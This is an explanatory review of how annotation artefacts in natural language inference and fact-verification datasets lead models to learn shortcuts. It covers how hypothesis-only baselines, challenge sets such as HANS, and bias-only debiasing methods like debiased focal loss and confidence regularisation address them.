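# Bias-only models for debiasing natural language inference: debiased focal loss and confidence regularisation

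## How do shortcuts get into inference datasets, and how are they exposed?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. A system labels each pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral, where neutral means that the premise leaves the truth of the hypothesis open. Researchers have long treated NLI as a test of language understanding because it requires a grasp of word meanings, negation, quantifiers and word order, as well as everyday knowledge. Classifiers trained on large collections of labelled pairs reach high scores, but often partly by learning accidental regularities, such as that a hypothesis containing a negation word is probably a contradiction. A dataset artefact is a regularity of this kind that comes from the way people made the dataset. A shortcut is a decision rule that a model learns from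 an artefact, and it works only on data gathered in the same way.

Debiasing methods try to train models that don't rely on the shortcut. One family first trains a deliberately weak classifier, the bias-only model, which has access to little besides the shortcut, and then uses its predictions to change what the main model learns. Debiased focal loss, product of experts and confidence regularisation all belong to this family. Most of the founding experiments date from 2018 to 2022 and used BERT or models of its generation. BERT is a pretrained language model from Google that others fine-tune for particular tasks.

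### Where the sentence pairs came from

In 2015 the field got its first really large NLI dataset. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, released the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), with 570,152 sentence pairs. They took the premises from existing captions of Flickr photographs and paid about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write the hypotheses. A worker saw a caption, without the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The instructions included a worked example for the premise "Two dogs are running through a field":

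- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

Since every premise gets one hypothesis per label, the labels are about equally common, and random guessing is right a third of the time. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more workers independently chose a label, and at least three of the five labels agreed in 98% of these cases. The labels are therefore mostly sound, but checking pairs one at a time cannot reveal a pattern that runs through thousands of correctly labelled pairs.

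MultiNLI (MNLI) used the same method on more varied text. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, collected 433,000 pairs with premises from ten genres, including telephone conversations, travel guides, fiction and the 9/11 Commission report. The training data and the "matched" test set cover five of these genres. The "mismatched" test set covers the other five, so it tests transfer to unfamiliar genres. It does not test for shortcuts, because workers wrote its hypotheses under the same three-part instructions.

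Workers who write hypotheses to order leave patterns in the data. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) looked for the words most strongly tied to each label and inferred the strategies that workers had probably used to write quickly. Easy ways to contradict a caption include negating it, with words such as *nobody*, *no*, *never* and *nothing*, and saying that the people in it are asleep, which rules out almost any activity. *Cat* is also tied to contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs. Neutral hypotheses add a purpose, a cause or an adjective that the premise does not settle. Entailed ones replace a specific word with a general one, such as *dog* with *animal*, or drop the exact number. Several of these strategies appear in the worked example in SNLI's instructions, and Gururangan and colleagues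 suspect that this example primed the workers.

Some words appear almost exclusively with one label. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) report in *HypoNLI* that 99.7% of the hypotheses containing "Nobody" in SNLI's training data are contradictions, compared with 77.1% in MNLI. No single word is very frequent, however, and the artefact consists of many small regularities, including sentence length. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words or punctuation marks, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer.

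Length also points to a different kind of artefact that involves both sentences, because the easiest way to write an entailed hypothesis is to remove words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) found 2,158 such cases in MNLI's training set that support the rule "shared words mean entailment" and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model can handle them by adding a second shortcut about negation and keeping the first.

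### Reading only the hypothesis

Hiding the premise is a simple way to measure how much the wording of the hypothesis reveals about the label. Inference requires both sentences, so any accuracy above the majority-class baseline (always answering with the most common label) must come from artefacts or general knowledge. Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as a bag of words and word pairs, on hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test set correctly, and 53.9% and 52.3% of MNLI's matched and mismatched sets, against baselines of between 34% and 36%.

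Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) independently found the same result in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. Their hypothesis-only model, which used a neural sentence encoder, scored 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MNLI's development data. They also tested eight other datasets, and the model beat the majority baseline (always predicting the most common label) on six of the ten. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MNLI, the two datasets for which people had been asked to write hypotheses. On three of the five datasets where people had only judged existing pairs, the model did no better than the majority baseline. Some of the signal in the other datasets came from legitimate knowledge. In one dataset built from annotations of semantic roles, the model could guess that experts are sentient and that a campaign is not, without seeing the premise.

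He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, repeated the test with BERT. Their hypothesis-only classifier reached 61.8% on SNLI and 52.5% on MNLI, against majority baselines of 34.2% and 35.4%. The SNLI figure is oddly low for a model so much stronger than fastText. It is best treated as a lower bound, because Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, got 72% from a hypothesis-only BERT trained on about a quarter of SNLI. They got 86–96% on hypotheses that language models had written to the same instructions.

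The problem extends to fact verification, a close relative of NLI in which a system judges whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or does not contain enough information. The standard dataset is FEVER, which takes its evidence from Wikipedia. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) reported in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* that a BERT classifier given only the claims scored 61.7%, against a baseline of 33.3%. Annotators had made false claims by altering true ones, and claims containing "did not" were labelled "refutes" 83% of the time. But BERT was pretrained on Wikipedia, so its score might have come from stored facts instead of the phrasing of the claims. To test this, the team trained a different claim-only model twice, once with pretrained word vectors and once with random ones. The random version still reached 54.1%, against 57.3% for the pretrained version,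 so most of the signal was in the phrasing. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reported that a claim-only RoBERTa (a successor to BERT) scored 79.1% when the "not enough information" cases were left out.

Dataset builders still run hypothesis-only tests, with varying rigour. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports hypothesis-only F1 scores of 21–29%, below the 33.3% of random guessing, and presents them as evidence that the dataset is robust to simple artefacts. But the test prompted off-the-shelf language models, which had no chance to learn the dataset's regularities. A classifier trained on the hypotheses, as in 2018, might find artefacts that these models missed.

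### Why ordinary training rewards the shortcut

That a hypothesis-only model can exploit an artefact does not prove that a model with both sentences does. The reason to expect it lies in the training objective. An NLI classifier computes one score per label, and the softmax function turns the scores $u_1, u_2, u_3$ into probabilities that are positive and add up to one:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{u_j}}{e^{u_1} + e^{u_2} + e^{u_3}}$$

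Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Cross-entropy loss then looks at the probability of the correct label only and takes its negative logarithm. If the first label is correct, the loss is 0.41; if the third is, 2.41. Training adjusts the model's parameters to bring down the average over all $N$ examples,

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i(y_i),$$

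where $p_i(y_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label $y_i$ of example $i$.

On SNLI hypotheses that contain "Nobody", a model that ignores the premise and always gives contradiction a probability of 0.997 has an average loss of about 0.02, compared with 1.10 for an even three-way guess. Reading the premise could reduce the loss by only another 0.02. The loss doesn't depend on how the model arrives at its probabilities, and the link between "Nobody" and contradiction is far easier to learn than inference.

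Test data from the same source will not reveal that a model relies on a shortcut, because the shortcut works there too. The debiasing literature therefore distinguishes between two kinds of accuracy. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on test data collected in the same way as the training data. Out-of-distribution accuracy, as this literature uses the term, is accuracy on data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. He and colleagues describe this shift using a shortcut feature $b(x)$ of an input $x$, such as the presence of "not". The probability of each label given the feature, $p(y \mid b(x))$, changes in the new data, though the feature itself may be just as common as before.

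They also tested how much models rely on such a feature by adding a label word to the start of every SNLI hypothesis. In training, the word named the correct label with a set probability and was otherwise random. In the test set, it was always random. Models trained in the ordinary way were robust when the probability was low. Their accuracy fell clearly once it exceeded about 60%, and had dropped by around 20 points at 90%, even though the original sentences were still in the input.

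### Test sets on which the shortcut fails

Researchers cannot control the strength of natural artefacts, so they build challenge sets, which are test sets where a named shortcut gives wrong answers. The quickest method is to select from existing data. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI and MNLI test sets into the examples that their hypothesis-only fastText model got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"). ESIM, a strong model of the time, scored 92.6% on SNLI's easy part and 71.3% on its hard part. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, applied the same procedure to MNLI's public development sets, which let others evaluate their models without the online submission that the official test set requires. In one hard example printed by Liu and colleagues, the premise has a bare-chested man and the hypothesis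 has "A gentleman with no chest hair". The label is entailment, although the word "no" is associated with contradiction.

Hard subsets are easy to build and made of natural sentences, but they still contain artefacts. If the contradictions that contain "no" are removed, the remaining "no" sentences are mostly neutral or entailed, so the word now predicts that the label is not contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues pointed this out themselves.

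McCoy and colleagues wrote their examples from scratch. Their set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), targets three versions of the rule that shared words mean entailment, each a special case of the one before. In all three examples the rule gives entailment and is wrong:

- Lexical overlap, where all words of the hypothesis occur in the premise: "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor".
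- Subsequence, where they occur there as an unbroken string: "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced".
- Constituent, where the string is a complete grammatical unit: "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept".

For each heuristic, HANS has ten sentence templates with 1,000 examples each. The heuristic gives the right answer in five templates and the wrong answer in the other five. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so a model's "neutral" and "contradiction" predictions both count as non-entailment. Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, were nearly perfect where the heuristic holds, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% where it fails. BERT scored 0% on examples that swap the subject and object. Crowd workers also found the sentences difficult (76% correct, against 97% for linguists), but they erred about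 equally often on both labels. The training data seems to be more responsible for the models' failures than the architecture, because BERT did very well on HANS after training on MNLI plus 30,000 examples of the same types.

Schuster and colleagues balanced FEVER data by hand to create the FEVER-Symmetric test set. They took an original pair, such as the claim "Aristotle spent time in Athens" with evidence that he joined Plato's Academy there, and wrote a second pair with the same label but opposite facts, in this case the claim "Aristotle did not visit Athens" with evidence that he never went. Swapping the evidence between the two pairs gives two more, both labelled "refutes". Each claim, including the one containing "did not", therefore appears once as supported and once as refuted. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on the ordinary development pairs to 58.3% on the newly written ones.

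The last task is paraphrase identification. Quora Question Pairs (QQP) holds about 400,000 pairs of questions from Quora, labelled for whether the two mean the same. Its non-paraphrases are mostly related questions in different words; among the roughly 1,000 pairs with identical words, only 20% are non-paraphrases. In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) added non-paraphrases that share most of their words. They swapped words within a sentence, using a language model to keep the result fluent, so that "Can a bad person become good?" became "Can a good person become bad?". They also translated sentences from Wikipedia into German and back, which mostly yields true paraphrases with a changed word order. Five people then judged each pair. A BERT model that scored over 90% on QQP scored 33% on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions.

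A raw score on any of these sets means little unless we know what a model would score using the shortcut alone, which varies a good deal between sets.

| Test set | Size | Labels | Score of the pure shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI hard | about a third of the test set | 3 | 0% for the classifier that selected it |
| MNLI hard | nearly half of the original set | 3 | 0% for the classifier that selected it |
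| HANS | 30,000 pairs | 2 | 50% (always "entailment") |
| FEVER-Symmetric | 956 pairs | 2 | 50% (any rule based on the claim alone) |
| PAWS, Quora part | 677 development pairs | 2 | about 31% (always "paraphrase") |

### From diagnosis to remedy

The hypothesis-only classifier was first used to expose shortcuts in datasets, and debiasing methods use it in training. A bias-only model is a classifier so restricted in what it sees or how much it can learn that it can predict labels only from the shortcut. The probability it assigns to a training example's correct label estimates how well the shortcut predicts that label. The crudest approach is to delete the examples that the bias-only model gets right. When He et al. tried this with their hypothesis-only BERT, the main model's accuracy on SNLI fell from 90.8% to 71.2%, because easy examples also teach real inferences, such as that a dog is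 an animal. Later methods therefore keep every example and use the bias-only model's prediction to adjust how much, or what, the main model learns from it. At test time, the main model usually makes predictions alone.

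## What does a bias-only model see, and how good must it be?

A bias-only model should do well on the training data and badly wherever the shortcut fails. Designers build one by either hiding part of the input or replacing the two sentences with a few measurements of them. Both methods require knowing the shortcut in advance, though later work tried to avoid this requirement. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) look for features that correlate with the label in the training data but are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with it in the test data.

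### Partial input and overlap features

A partial-input model receives only the hypothesis for NLI and only the claim for FEVER. Only the input is restricted, so the classifier can be large or small. He et al. fine-tuned a full BERT on hypotheses, while Karimi Mahabadi et al. used a shallow network with three hidden layers.

A model that sees only one sentence also cannot detect shortcuts that involve both. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) gives an SNLI example with a premise about a boy smiling at the camera and the hypothesis "The young boy is crying". A hypothesis-only model gets this pair wrong because the most similar hypotheses in the training data have a different label. Adding only the premise's last noun, "camera", corrects the prediction because the closest training pairs are now contradictions. The input still leaves out "smiling", so the model with the added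 word is also using a shortcut, but one that a hypothesis-only model cannot detect.

Word overlap also involves both sentences. For HANS, the challenge set on which shared words do not guarantee entailment, both teams therefore gave their bias-only models a short list of measurements:

| Feature | Clark and colleagues | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All hypothesis words occur in the premise | yes | yes |
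| The hypothesis is an unbroken string within the premise | yes | yes |
| The hypothesis is a subtree of the premise's parse tree | no | yes |
| Amount of overlap | share of hypothesis words found in the premise | number of shared words divided by the length of the premise |
| Similarity of meaning | average and maximum distance between each word and its closest match, using fastText word vectors | minimum, mean and maximum similarity of BERT's word representations |
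| Classifier | linear | two hidden layers of six units |

These features capture almost nothing about who did what to whom. For the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor", the hypotheses "The actor paid the doctor" and "The doctor paid the actor" have identical values on all of Clark and colleagues' features, so the classifier must give them the same probabilities, although only the first follows. *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) used overlap features of this kind for both HANS and PAWS, a paraphrase challenge set in which high word overlap is also an unreliable cue. The first three features in the table are also the three heuristics that HANS targets. Gains on HANS therefore show what is possible when the designer knows in advance which shortcut will fail on the test.

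Both teams made the bias-only model treat neutral and contradiction alike. High overlap is evidence for entailment, but low overlap is little help in deciding between the other two labels, and HANS doesn't distinguish between them. Clark and colleagues forced the model to give neutral and contradiction equal probability, so that if entailment gets 0.8, the others get 0.1 each. Without this constraint, the model could pick up some incidental difference between the two labels, and debiasing would then disturb a distinction unrelated to the targeted shortcut. They also weighted the training data so that entailment and non-entailment counted equally, because otherwise the model could have learned only that two thirds of the pairs are not entailments.

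### Matching the model to the shortcut

He et al. compared three bias-only models while keeping the rest of the method fixed. They trained the main model by residual fitting, which is equivalent to a product of experts. The first bias-only model was the hypothesis-only BERT. The second was a bag-of-words model, which adds up the word vectors of each sentence and so uses both sentences but not their word order. The third used hand-crafted features: the words the sentences share, the words found only in the hypothesis, an overlap score, the difference in length, and whether "not" or "n't" occurs.

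The table shows how a BERT main model performed with each. The SNLI column comes from models trained on SNLI, and the others from models trained on MNLI. The HANS columns give F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for entailment and then for non-entailment. A model that always answers "entailment" would score 66.7 and 0.

| Bias-only model | SNLI accuracy | MNLI accuracy | HANS lexical overlap | HANS subsequence | HANS constituent |
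|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 90.8 | 84.5 | 67.2 / 7.8 | 66.7 / 0.4 | 68.1 / 11.9 |
| Hypothesis-only | 89.8 | 84.3 | 84.7 / 79.8 | 69.0 / 23.7 | 72.7 / 40.8 |
| Bag-of-words | 84.7 | 82.1 | 80.8 / 75.2 | 68.5 / 29.5 | 71.5 / 40.3 |
| Hand-crafted | 86.5 | 81.7 | 77.4 / 70.9 | 71.2 / 41.2 | 75.8 / 61.0 |

On subsequence and constituent cases, the hand-crafted features gave clearly the best results. He and colleagues attribute this to the hand-crafted model having captured exactly the rule that HANS is designed to penalise, since it answered "entailment" every time when tested alone on HANS. Two older and weaker main models, ESIM and the Decomposable Attention model, also did best with the hand-crafted model on non-entailment cases in all three categories.

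BERT's lexical overlap scores don't fit this explanation, because the best bias-only model there was the hypothesis-only one, which cannot measure overlap. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues did not see such a benefit. With a hypothesis-only model, their BERT scored between 60.4% and 60.6% on HANS as a whole, slightly below the 61.9% it scored with ordinary training. The lexical overlap result may be partly chance, since HANS scores vary by several points between training runs and He and colleagues give no spread for theirs.

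Including a feature in the hand-crafted model does not guarantee a gain either. Its features covered negation words, but debiasing with it barely helped on a stress test that appends "false is not true" to examples. BERT's F1 on entailment rose only from 2.4 to 4.3, compared with 17.9 when the bag-of-words model was used instead. He et al. suggest that the appended phrases also disturb models in other ways.

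The comparison is cleaner in question answering. Adversarial SQuAD adds to each passage a distractor sentence that resembles the question. Clark and colleagues' bias-only model picked the sentence that shared the most distinctive words with the question. With a product of experts, the main model's F1 on the harder version of the test rose from 42.5 to 44.4. They then made the bias-only model ignore numbers and pronouns, because the distractors never repeat those from the question, and F1 rose to 47.2. Fitting the bias more closely more than doubled the gain, but it required detailed knowledge of how the test was built.

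### Why a bag-of-words model removes too much

The bag-of-words model was the most accurate of He and colleagues' three bias-only models, with 81.2% on SNLI and 66.1% on MNLI. Debiasing with it also caused the largest drop in BERT's SNLI score, 6.1 points. Much of the bag-of-words model's accuracy was legitimate. A model given the words of both sentences can learn, for example, that "running" in one conflicts with "asleep" in the other. Such links are part of inference, and the words in a sentence narrow down what it can mean, even without their order. The debiasing method reduces the training signal whether the bag-of-words model succeeds through these links or through shortcuts, so the main model learns less about word meaning.

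How much this lowers accuracy depends on what else the main model can learn. The Decomposable Attention model compares words across the two sentences but ignores their order, so it is close to a bag-of-words model itself. Its SNLI accuracy fell from 85.3% to 62.6%. BERT could still learn from syntax and context.

An experiment by He and colleagues supports this account. They added label words to the hypotheses, which let them build an ideal bias-only model that saw only the added word. The main model was more accurate when trained with this model than with a hypothesis-only model, which had also picked up useful information from the rest of the hypothesis.

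### How strong should it be?

Most early work assumed that a weak classifier would be enough. In *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested this with bias-only models ranging from a simple classifier (logistic regression for MNLI, a small neural network for FEVER) to BERT-base, the same size as the main model. For each shortcut, they trained the bias-only model only on examples that exhibit it and combined it with the main model in a product of experts. They then measured the main model's accuracy on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

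| Shortcut | No bias-only model | Simple classifier | BERT-tiny | BERT-base | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI: all hypothesis words in premise | 28.6 | 38.9 | 45.3 | 37.8 | BERT-tiny |
| MNLI: hypothesis is a subsequence | 14.4 | 26.5 | 29.5 | 29.9 | BERT-mini (33.8) |
| MNLI: negation in hypothesis | 77.2 | 77.7 | 77.1 | 60.8 | simple classifier |
| FEVER: claim only | 82.5 | 87.8 | 86.9 | 89.8 | BERT-base |
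| FEVER: evidence only | 88.1 | 94.2 | 96.0 | 93.9 | BERT-tiny |

No size of bias-only model was best throughout. Many of the differences are within the variation over three runs, so the exact ranking means little, but the 16-point loss with BERT-base on negation is too large to dismiss. Zhao and colleagues warn that an oversized bias-only model can learn real inference, which the product of experts then removes from the main model.

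Combining the best bias-only models for MNLI raised accuracy on HANS to 70.6%, compared with 67.1% for logistic regression and 63.1% for ordinary training. Accuracy on MNLI's matched development set fell from 83.8% to 81.5%. Confidence regularisation reached practically the same HANS score (70.5%) without lowering MNLI accuracy. A bias-only model for an irrelevant shortcut could do harm. One trained on negation examples lowered the HANS score to 59.9%, but this is weak evidence because the drop is about one standard deviation between runs.

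High accuracy can also have causes other than shortcuts. In *DBR*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer network on just three words from each MNLI example and report 97.25% accuracy on examples from the training set. A full BERT scores 84.5% on the development set. Three words are unlikely to reveal the label so reliably. More likely, the label leaked in through the choice of words, because a BERT model already trained on the same data selected them by how much they contributed to the correct label.

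The main model may not rely on a shortcut even when the bias-only model does. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) makes this point in its title. In *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021) tested how well the two agree on MNLI and FEVER, using both partial-input and low-capacity bias-only models. In around a third to a half of instances, the bias-only model could not predict the main model's behaviour, and the two relied on very different parts of the input. They conclude that down-weighting such examples wastes training data.

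### Why the probabilities matter

Two bias-only models can predict the same labels and still affect training differently, because debiasing uses their probabilities. In the simplest scheme, an example's weight is one minus the probability that the bias-only model gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.6 gives a weight of 0.4, while 0.99 gives 0.01, which leaves the example with almost no effect on training. In confidence regularisation, the same probability determines how much the method flattens the training target. Some versions also depend on whether the prediction was right. *Enhancing the QA Model through a Multi-domain Debiasing Framework* (2026), which applies confidence regularisation to question answering, sets the value to zero whenever the bias-only model's answer is wrong.

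The probabilities should therefore be calibrated, meaning that of all the cases to which the model gives 0.8, about 80% should turn out as predicted. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, worked out what happens otherwise. They divide an input $x$ into shortcut features $x^B$ and features $x^S$ whose relation to the label is stable, and assume that the two are independent once the label $y$ is known. Then

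$$P(y \mid x) \propto \frac{P(y \mid x^B)\,P(y \mid x^S)}{P(y)}.$$

The aim is to recover $P(y \mid x^S)$. When the labels are equally common, dividing $P(y \mid x)$ by the label's true probability given the shortcut does this. A product of experts in effect divides by the bias-only model's estimate of that probability.

Suppose there are two labels, the shortcut alone makes entailment 90% likely, and the stable features alone make it 30% likely. The odds are 9:1 and 3:7, which multiply to 27:7, or a 79% probability of entailment. A calibrated bias-only model predicts 90%, and dividing by 9:1 recovers the correct 30%. If it predicts 70% instead, the division removes too little, and the main model still follows the shortcut, giving entailment 62%. An overconfident bias-only model removes too much. If the shortcut is the same and the stable features make entailment 80% likely, but the bias-only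 model predicts 99%, the main model ends up at 27% and rejects a correct entailment.

Xiong and colleagues proved two general results for the two-label case. First, once the bias-only model's calibration error exceeds a certain threshold, the main model agrees with the stable features less often as the error grows. Second, the debiased model departs from the best guess for the training distribution exactly when the bias-only model gives that guess a higher probability than the full input warrants. In the first example above, the best guess is entailment at 79%, the calibrated bias-only model gives it 90%, and the debiased model switches to non-entailment. Debiasing therefore reduces accuracy on ordinary test data even when the bias-only model is perfectly calibrated, and overconfidence reduces it further.

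In their experiments, they calibrated the trained bias-only model before training a BERT main model. One technique, temperature scaling, divides the bias-only model's scores by a constant before the softmax, which changes its confidence but never its predicted label. The other, Dirichlet calibration, is more flexible and can change the predicted label. The table gives their results for a product of experts, averaged over five runs. The bias-only model used overlap features for MNLI and the claim alone for FEVER.

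| Calibration | Error, overlap model | MNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy | Error, claim-only model | FEVER-Symmetric accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | – | 84.2 | 61.2 | – | 56.5 |
| None | 9.83 | 82.8 | 68.1 | 7.11 | 62.0 |
| Temperature scaling | 7.70 | 83.9 | 69.1 | 6.23 | 63.3 |
| Dirichlet | 4.47 | 84.1 | 70.7 | 1.73 | 65.9 |

Dirichlet calibration did best, but it also raised the overlap model's own accuracy from 54.8% to 69.9%, so better predictions may explain part of its gain. Only temperature scaling isolates the effect of confidence, and it added about one point on each challenge set. On HANS, that gain is well within the standard deviation of around three points. With the overlap model, MNLI accuracy recovered more clearly, from 82.8% to 83.9%, which fits the theory because that model had been overconfident. The hypothesis-only model had been underconfident, so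 temperature scaling made it more confident, and MNLI accuracy fell from 83.2% to 82.9%.

Calibration did not help every method. In learned-mixin, a variant of product of experts by Clark and colleagues, the main model learns how much weight to give the bias-only model on each example. Its HANS score fell from 65.5% to 63.2% with temperature scaling and to 62.7% with Dirichlet calibration. Xiong and colleagues note that their theory doesn't cover this variant, because the learned weight changes which bias-only probabilities would be best.

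## How does debiased focal loss down-weight the easy examples?

Debiased focal loss (DFL) multiplies each training example's cross-entropy by a weight that is small when the bias-only model gives the correct label a high probability. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples that the bias-only model gets wrong. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues adapted DFL from focal loss, a computer vision method that doesn't use a bias-only model.

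### Focal loss in object detection

Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, wanted to train a detector that checks about 100,000 candidate regions of an image in a single pass. Nearly all of these regions show only background, and the network soon recognises most of them easily. Each easy region adds little to the loss, but together they swamp the few regions that contain an object. Focal loss shrinks the contribution of examples that the network already classifies well. If $p$ is the network's probability for the correct label, then

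$$\mathrm{FL} = -(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p .$$

The focusing parameter $\gamma$ is zero or greater. At zero, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy, and higher values down-weight easy examples more. Lin and colleagues got their best results with $\gamma = 2$.

Suppose a model assigns the correct class a probability of $p = 0.9$ for each of 1,000 background regions in an image and $p = 0.1$ for one object. Under cross-entropy, the background contributes 105 to the total loss and the object 2.3. Focal loss with $\gamma = 2$ reduces these to 1.05 and 1.87, so the object contributes more than all the background regions combined.

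Focal loss concentrates on examples with large errors, which is risky if some of them have wrong labels. Robust loss functions instead limit the influence of these examples, in case they are outliers.

### Focal loss without a bias-only model

MNLI has a similar imbalance, since only a few hundred of its training examples contradict the rule that shared words mean entailment. *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics* (Rajič, Stresec and colleagues, 2022) tested whether plain focal loss would make a model learn more from these examples. The study trained BERT and InferSent with six values of $\gamma$. InferSent is an older model that encodes each sentence separately with a recurrent network. The table shows some of the results for BERT trained on MNLI, averaged over five runs.

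| $\gamma$ | MNLI | MNLI hard | HANS, entailment cases | HANS, non-entailment cases | HANS overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cross-entropy) | 83.8 | 76.1 | 99.6 | 4.8 | 52.2 |
| 2 | 83.4 | 75.3 | 98.6 | 11.2 | 54.9 |
| 5 | 82.7 | 74.4 | 92.0 | 27.1 | 59.5 |
| 10 | 81.8 | 73.5 | 19.8 | 92.7 | 56.2 |

At $\gamma = 5$, HANS accuracy rose by seven points, but accuracy fell on the hard examples, which focal loss is meant to help with. At $\gamma = 10$, the model had mostly switched from answering "entailment" on HANS to answering "non-entailment", which is no better evidence of understanding.

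Even the gain at $\gamma = 5$ depended on the training schedule. Rajič and colleagues kept the version of each model with the lowest validation loss, but HANS accuracy was still improving at that point. When they trained for longer, the cross-entropy model reached 64.8% on HANS and the best focal loss model reached 65.2%. Focal loss also made it harder to learn from counterexamples. After they added 1,000 HANS examples to the training data, BERT scored 94.2% with cross-entropy and 67.6% with $\gamma = 5$.

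Focal loss down-weights an example when the model is confident, whether that confidence comes from a shortcut or a sound inference. It also does little to increase certainty once the model has the right answer. At $\gamma = 10$, the probabilities for the correct label clustered around 0.5. Rajič and colleagues recommend debiased focal loss instead, because its weights come from an explicit estimate of the bias.

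### Weighting by the bias-only model's confidence

In DFL, the weight depends on $b_i$, the bias-only model's probability for the correct label of example $i$, while $p_i$ is still the main model's probability for that label:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-b_i)^{\gamma}\log p_i .$$

The preprint by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues omits the leading minus sign from the formula. As written, the formula would train the main model to avoid the correct label. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) includes the sign.

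Since $b_i$ does not depend on the main model's parameters, each example's gradient is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by the weight. The main model can still reduce its loss by becoming more certain of a correct answer, but unlike in standard focal loss, the weight does not shrink as the main model's confidence grows.

| Bias-only probability for the correct label | $\gamma = 0$ | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 2$ | $\gamma = 3$ |
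|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (confidently wrong) | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| 1/3 (guessing) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 (confidently right) | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

With $\gamma = 2$, an example loses more than half its weight even when the shortcut reveals nothing about its label and the bias-only model can only guess. The ratios between weights matter more than the absolute weights, because shrinking every example by the same factor would have much the same effect as lowering the learning rate. Compared with an example where $b = 0.9$, a guessed example counts 44 times as much, and one where $b = 0.1$ counts 81 times as much.

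The column for $\gamma = 1$ is the simple reweighting baseline that Clark and colleagues compared with their own methods. The baseline scored 69.2% on HANS, almost the same as DFL with $\gamma = 2$ (69.3%), although the two teams used different overlap features and training procedures. It was much less useful on some other tasks, including synthetic data where the shortcut could rule out only one label. Li and colleagues still used it as a baseline in 2025.

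### How much of the shortcut the weights remove

About 997 of every 1,000 SNLI hypotheses containing "Nobody" are contradictions. Ordinary training weights all examples equally, so the contradictions outweigh the others 997 to 3. If a bias-only model gives contradiction a probability of 0.997 on each example, debiased focal loss with $\gamma = 1$ gives each contradiction a weight of 0.003 and each of the others a weight of almost 1, so both groups have a total weight of about 3. With $\gamma = 2$, the contradictions have a total weight of only about 0.009 and the others still have about 3, which makes "Nobody" strong evidence against contradiction in the weighted training data.

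The same effect follows from the loss function. Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the true probability of label $y$ for input $x$, and $b(y)$ the bias-only model's probability for that label. A main model flexible enough to minimise DFL exactly would predict

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)\,(1-b(y))^{\gamma}}{\sum_k P(k \mid x)\,(1-b(k))^{\gamma}} .$$

In the two-label example from the previous section, entailment was 79% likely given all the evidence, 90% given the shortcut alone and 30% given the stable features alone. With $\gamma = 1$, the formula gives 30%, so the weighting removes exactly the shortcut's contribution. With $\gamma = 2$, it gives 4.5%, a large overcorrection. The match at $\gamma = 1$ is exact only when there are two labels and the bias-only model is calibrated.

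Real models should overcorrect less, because the premise and hypothesis together usually determine the label. If one label has a true probability of 1, the weights do not change $p^*$, only how strongly each example influences a model with limited capacity and training time.

Debiased focal loss is likely to give a high weight to an example with a wrong label, because the bias-only model will often have predicted the correct label. Easy examples have almost no effect on training, and Clark and colleagues say that their own methods in effect shrink the training set in this way. They would prefer a method that made the model solve the easy examples without the shortcut, but a single number per example cannot specify how the model should solve it.

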